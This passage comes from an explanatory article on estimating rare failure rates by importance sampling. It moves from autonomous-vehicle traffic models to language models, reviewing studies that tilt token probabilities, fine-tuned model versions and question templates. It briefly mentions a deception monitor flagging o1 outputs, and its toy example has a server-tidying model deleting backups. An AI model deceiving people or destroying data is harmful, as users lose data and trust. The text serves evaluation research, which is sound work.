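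All these comparisons use the same traffic model on both sides. They support the weighting, but they don't test Feng and colleagues' claim that crash rates in their simulated traffic can represent safety on real roads.

### Fitting the traffic to crash records

Two follow-up papers consider whether the traffic is realistic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the altered traffic in a "driving intelligence test" and reports that its ordinary traffic produces realistic crash rates and crash types. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) notes that traffic with realistic everyday driving may still have the wrong rate of dangerous events, because recordings contain few of them. It therefore adjusts the probabilities of human errors until the simulated frequency of each crash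 type is close to the observed one.

The fitting method assumes that an error's contribution to crashes is proportional to its probability, and finds the error probabilities that minimise the total deviation across crash types. The assumption holds only for small changes, so the method repeats the fit in several rounds. The frequency of the triple failure, for example, is not proportional to the disturbance probabilities but grows with their cube.

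A good fit to crash records isn't independent evidence for the model, because the fitting used those records. Crash totals also don't determine how often each kind of error happens. If inattention and misjudged gaps both cause rear-end crashes, many combinations of the two give the same total. The records come from human drivers, who may easily handle some mistakes by other drivers that would confuse an automated planner. Such mistakes cause few crashes today, so crash records provide little information about how often they happen.

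### Reusing runs under another model

A precise estimate under a wrong model can mislead, because its confidence interval covers only the randomness of sampling. *TeraSim* (2025), which also uses altered traffic to speed up testing, accepts that accurate crash rates require traffic representative of real driving. A tester can at least find out how much the answer depends on the model, often without new simulations. For another disturbance model p', each stored failure gets the weight p'(τ)/q(τ) in place of p(τ)/q(τ). If the stored runs are draws from f, this amounts to

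μ' = μ × the average of p'(τ)/p(τ)

In the safety-margin example, if the chance of shrinking is really 0.2 instead of 0.1, a direct collision is 8 times as probable and a collision with one detour is about 14 times as probable. The average of these ratios over f is 9.65, and multiplying the original collision probability of 1/820 by it gives the correct value of 1/85. About 31 stored collisions are enough to estimate this average with a relative error of 10%.

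Reweighting the stored runs fails when the new model is too different. The estimate's variance becomes infinite once the chance of shrinking reaches about 0.31, even though the stored policy can produce every possible collision. At 0.4, for example, the true collision probability is 8/65, but much of it comes from collisions with many detours, which hardly ever appear among the stored runs.

Long runs are even more sensitive. In the example with 400 sensor errors, if every standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, about 8,000 stored failures provide as much information as one draw from the corrected model. If every standard deviation is 20% larger, it takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ stored failures. The tester then has to simulate again, though the old policy may still be a good starting point.

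Reweighting also can't account for disturbances that the stored proposal never generates. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) simulated aggressive drivers and reweighted the results to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. The estimate is unbiased only if the aggressive traffic can also produce the crashes that involve hesitant or unusually slow drivers. Changing the planner or the vehicle's physics also requires new runs, because the same disturbances then lead to different states.

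### Worst cases within a family of models

A tester who can't decide on one model can calculate the highest failure probability that any plausible model allows. For a small problem, the recursion for v needs only one change:

v(s) = max Σ p'(x|s) v(s'), taking the largest value over all permitted probabilities p' in state s

If the chance of shrinking the safety margin could be anything from 0.05 to 0.2, the probability of failure is between 1/7,240 (at 0.05) and 1/85 (at 0.2). The range is wide because the tester doesn't know that chance more precisely.

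A broader family of models may make the limit too loose to be of much use. Suppose μ is 10⁻⁵ under the assumed model, and the tester allows any model whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from it is at most 0.01 over a whole run. The failure probability could then be as high as 0.0023, or 226 times μ. In that worst case, safe runs look the same as under the assumed model, so only failures would reveal the difference, and the tester would need about 1,300 real runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. This case is also implausible, because real disturbances would have to favour failure in every state, as they do under a weak version of the zero-variance policy. A narrower family excludes such cases, but the tester then needs evidence that the true model belongs to it.

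### Checking against the road

Road data can provide that evidence, though rarely by counting an autonomous vehicle's crashes. In their 2023 study, Feng and colleagues put the human crash rate at about 1.9 per million miles and cite estimates that an autonomous vehicle would need hundreds of millions of test miles to show comparable safety. Human drivers have already covered that distance, so a tester can simulate traffic made up only of human-like drivers and compare the results with crash records not used to fit the model. This tests the traffic model but not how the autonomous vehicle responds to the traffic.

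Near misses allow an earlier check of the model than crashes do because they are more common. If the model predicts one near miss per thousand runs, 10,000 comparable stretches of real driving should contain about ten, which is enough to detect a several-fold error. Agreement on the near-miss rate doesn't show how many near misses would become crashes.

The failures sampled from f also show what to measure first. If most of them depend on one kind of disturbance, the tester can measure how often it occurs on the road without waiting for a crash. The commercial truck's simulated collisions involved a leftward bias in its position errors, so the tester would record how long such a bias lasts in real sensors, as well as how large it gets.

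## Rare failures of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless answer many thousands of times and then a harmful one.

Developers often look for such failures by sampling outputs and counting how many fail. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's safety report on o1, in which a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of the outputs for 100,000 prompts. OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra gives the share for a different failure as 0.0%, which doesn't show how rare that failure is.

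### Tokens as disturbances

Text generation fits the zero-variance construction exactly. The state s is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the disturbance x is the next token. Appending x to s gives the next state s', so the transition is deterministic. Because the state contains the whole history of the run, it needs no added clock or counter.

The model computes p(x|s), so the tester doesn't have to assume it, as they would for sensor noise or traffic. The test only has to use the deployed system's sampling settings. Temperature, for example, changes how common unlikely tokens are, and so changes μ.

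For a complete text, v is 1 if the text counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. The recursion for v is the same as before, and the policy multiplies each token's ordinary probability by v(s')/v(s).

Suppose a model that tidies a server writes two-token commands. The first token is "move" or "delete", and the second is "logs" or "backups". Any command whose second token is "backups" is a failure.

| First token | Ordinary probability | Chance that "backups" follows | Probability under the policy |
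|---|---|---|---|
| move | 0.8 | 0.0005 | 0.4 |
| delete | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.6 |

The failure probability μ is 0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.003 = 0.001. The policy writes "delete" with probability 0.2 × 0.003/0.001 = 0.6 and always continues with "backups", because v is 0 after "logs". The weight of "move backups" is (0.8/0.4) × (0.0005/1) = 0.001 and that of "delete backups" is (0.2/0.6) × (0.003/1) = 0.001, so both equal μ.

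A simpler sampler might keep the first token's distribution unchanged and force the second token to be "backups". Every run would still fail, but 80% of the failures would be "move backups", twice the true share. Those runs would have a weight of 0.0005, and the rest 0.003. Estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% would take 100 runs instead of one, while plain sampling would need 99,900.

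### What is harder than driving

The table of v is far too large to compute. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of possible ten-token outputs at about 10⁴⁷. Text also often has no natural measure of closeness to failure, comparable to the gap between two vehicles, that could guide a search before the first failure appears.

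A simulator can detect a collision reliably, but the test programs and models that usually judge text make mistakes. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 outputs and the judge wrongly flags one safe output in 10,000. About ten of every eleven flagged outputs would be false alarms, and a perfect sampler would reproduce them in that proportion. Sampling more outputs doesn't help, because the definition of failure includes the judge's mistakes.

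An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, also receives replies from those tools and from its users. If these replies are random and the tester can't control them, then whatever token policy the tester uses, some runs will end safely, as with the uncontrolled transitions discussed earlier.

### Twist functions

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many texts in parallel, using a learned estimate of v for partial texts, called a twist function, ψ. When a token extends a text from s to s', the method multiplies the text's weight by ψ(s')/ψ(s). It then copies texts in proportion to their weights, keeping the promising ones and dropping others, much as splitting does with simulated runs. For a completed text, the true outcome, 1 or 0, replaces ψ.

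The ideal ψ for sampling failures is v. In the two-token example, about 800 of 1,000 partial texts would start with "move" and 200 with "delete". Weighting them by 0.0005 and 0.003 respectively and resampling would leave about 400 and 600, the same proportions as among actual failures. If the sampler also draws each token from the zero-variance policy, the weights are all equal, so no texts need to be copied or dropped. An inaccurate ψ makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, provided ψ is never zero where failure is possible.

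In 2024, Zhao and colleagues trained twist functions for language models to steer sampling towards high-reward outputs. Yang and colleagues point out that the same framework can estimate a failure probability if the reward is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, but training then needs examples of failing text, which the tester lacks.

A version without learned twists scored each partial text by looking two tokens ahead. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling, because copying partial texts left too few different texts. This result doesn't show how well a well-trained twist function would perform.

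### Adapting a copy of the model in rounds

Yang and colleagues' iterative unalignment method uses a modified copy of the language model as its proposal q. Changing the copy's weights changes its token probabilities after every possible text, so nobody has to list the texts. Training takes 300 rounds of 128 sampled texts. Each round adjusts the copy to raise a substitute score related to the event and to lower KL(q‖p), the copy's divergence from the original model p. Among policies that always fail, the zero-variance policy has the lowest KL(q‖p). If the importance weights become too uneven, the method penalises divergence more strongly.

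After training, Yang and colleagues freeze the copy, sample new texts from it, and weight each one by p(τ)/q(τ). The substitute score affects only the training, and the estimate uses the exact definition of the event.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters. In most of these events, a particular word or word fragment appears in the opening of a story, which is harmless but has a probability that can be checked. At each step of an ordinary run, they recorded the probability that the word would come next, and added these probabilities up until the word first appeared. The expected value of this sum is exactly μ, the probability of the event, so averaging the sum over runs gives an estimate of μ even if the word never appears in any of them. For one event, about a million runs gave an estimate of 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative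 standard error of 0.74%. Counting appearances would need about 4.6 trillion runs for the same precision.

The table shows how many texts GPT-2 Small had to produce for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of μ. The single-word rows are averages over ten words.

| Event | μ | Plain sampling | Iterative unalignment, after training | Saving in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
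| One word in 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| One word in 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| Three words in a set order, in 10 tokens | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three words in any order, in 10 tokens | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |

A factor of ten is a loose standard. Plain sampling meets it with about 3/μ runs, just enough for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. But when Yang and colleagues tightened the standard to a factor of about three, the saving for single words was still more than 800-fold. Estimates for Gemma-2 had larger errors than those for GPT-2 Small but still needed far fewer texts than plain sampling.

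The smaller gain may be because the proposal has to cover all six orders in which the three words can appear. For three-word events with probabilities of 8 × 10⁻⁵ or more, training the copy took more computation than plain sampling would have.

The substitute score in these tests was almost ideal because, for a single word, it was that word's average log-probability. The error grew when Yang and colleagues used a proposal trained for one word on events that also required or allowed other words. For a failure such as an agent deleting a customer's data, the tester would have to devise a score. If that score leaves out some way of failing, the penalty on divergence can't correct the omission.

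### Estimating from two versions of a model

Reichherzer and colleagues take their proposal from the developer's training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to write secure code, which made insecure code rare. In one case, the failure was comparing two secret tokens with a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

The difference between the token probabilities of two versions of the model defines a scale, α. The later version is at −1, the earlier one is at 0, and failures become more common at positive values. Reichherzer and colleagues choose a value, α*, without a judge by measuring how far the outputs diverge from the earlier version's as α grows. They then judge 1,024 outputs at α* and use them for two estimates.

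One is the usual importance sampling estimate. The other extrapolates the failure rate P from α* to the value of interest, β:

P(β) ≈ P(α*) exp[(β − α*) g]

Here g is the slope of log P at α*, where P is the total probability of all failing outputs. So g equals the average, over failures sampled at α*, of the slope of each failure's log-probability. These slopes can be computed from the token probabilities, so estimating g does not require a second batch at another value of α.

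In the secret-token case, 124 of the 1,024 outputs failed at α* = 4.5. If g were 2, the estimate for the earlier version would be 0.121 × e⁻⁹, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and it would be about 2.5 times as high if g were 1.8. The formula also assumes that log P is linear from α* to β.

Of 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of independent direct counts, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. On short expressions, the typical error was a factor of 1.36. Importance sampling from a proposal chosen with a judged pilot sample reduced this to 1.19, but the pilot raised the number of judged outputs over 14 cases from about 14,000 to 56,000. On whole functions, which can fail in more varied ways, the two estimates from the same batch often disagreed. The table shows five of the twelve function targets. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose program also appeared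 among the failures sampled at α*.

| Coverage | Failure rate from direct count | Extrapolation divided by count | Importance sampling divided by count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.88 | 1.08 |

A tester can't measure coverage without the direct count, but a large gap between the two estimates, such as the factor of 100 in the first row, is a warning of poor coverage. Close estimates are weaker evidence of good coverage. In the third row, they differ only threefold, but both are far too low.

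The second and third rows come from the same task, converting a file from one format to another, and also show the effect of an imperfect judge. All 13 failures in these two direct counts were programs that loaded the file safely but didn't catch one kind of error. They failed the benchmark's security test without being shown to be unsafe. The measured failure rate of about one in 10,000 at these two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of how often the model writes dangerous code.

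### One sequence that was never drawn

In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues shifted the proposal along the α scale and repeated the importance sampling for 35 targets, with 1,024 outputs per case at each setting. At α* and at two units above it, every estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. At three units above, the median error was only a factor of 1.33, but the estimate for one target was too low by a factor of 283.

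At the previous setting, a single output sequence had supplied 99.1% of that target's estimate, but the next batch didn't contain it. The batch did contain other failures, so neither the failure count nor the median error over the targets would have revealed this under-coverage. The experiment used one random seed, so it doesn't show how often such misses happen.

### Tilting the question instead of the tokens

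In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) change which questions the model receives without changing its token probabilities. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. They took nine templates for school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 questions from each. In ordinary operation, every question is equally likely. The model answers a question several times and fails if the majority answer is wrong.

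The failures were concentrated on a few of the values used to fill in the templates. On one template about juggling balls, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had 82% of its failures when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to sample such values more often, treating each blank in the template separately. They also mixed in some ordinary questions to limit the importance weights.

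This method took up to 156 times fewer questions than uniform sampling to reach a confidence interval of the same width. The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 answers per vote. On that template, the gain was 2.75-fold with eight answers and 1.06-fold with four. Most of the other gains were also far smaller, and there was almost none where failures were spread evenly. The gains are somewhat overstated because each is based on whichever training size turned out best.

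Kim and colleagues aim for a proposal proportional to pQ, where Q is the chance that the vote on a question is wrong, and describe it as having the least variance. This is correct if the vote on each question always comes out the same way. Otherwise, by the earlier result on uncontrolled outcomes, the square-root rule has a variance at least as low. Counting more answers per vote pushes Q towards 0 or 1, where the two rules agree.

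On one template with 16 answers per vote, the failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An ordinary benchmark would hardly separate these models, but all three rates are at least 25 times the five-nines level of 0.001%. When a model had no failures in a million evaluations, Kim and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.00053%, calculated without importance sampling. That limit would meet the five-nines standard, but the evaluations reused 16 to 40 stored answers per question, so they contain less evidence than a million new votes would.

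The question probabilities are again an assumption. If 2/7 appeared half as often in real users' questions as it does in the juggling template, the failure rate of gpt-oss-20b on these questions would fall by 41%.

### From short outputs to long agent tasks

The code experiments are the most relevant of the three for a developer deciding whether to release a model. They suggest that about a thousand judged outputs and a few thousand unjudged ones are usually enough to estimate a failure rate near one in 100,000 to within a factor of three. That is precise enough if the acceptable rate is ten times higher or lower. The developer needs an earlier version of the model and the token probabilities of both versions. Outside testers of a closed model rarely have these, but Kim and colleagues' method needs only the model's answers.

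None of the three studies tested an agent. The word events used at most 50 tokens and the functions were short, while an agent may write thousands of tokens in one task. By the exp(D) rule, a small mismatch per token that hardly matters over 50 tokens could make a proposal useless over 2,000. Most tokens in a long task probably have little effect on whether it fails, and a proposal could leave those at their ordinary probabilities. Feng and colleagues did this for traffic by intervening only at critical moments, but the three language-model studies didn't test an equivalent for text.

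The experiments also include no tools or users. A tool that always gives the same reply to the same command adds no randomness, and its reply becomes part of the text. If a second language model plays the user, the tester can read its token probabilities and tilt them too, but must then also assume that it imitates real users well. The tester cannot control a live website or a real person.

Checking the estimates would also take a lot of machine time. If an agent task takes ten minutes, measuring a failure rate of one in 10,000 to within 10% by plain sampling takes a million runs, or 19 years of machine time. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, the same check would take about two years of machine time, or a week on 100 machines.
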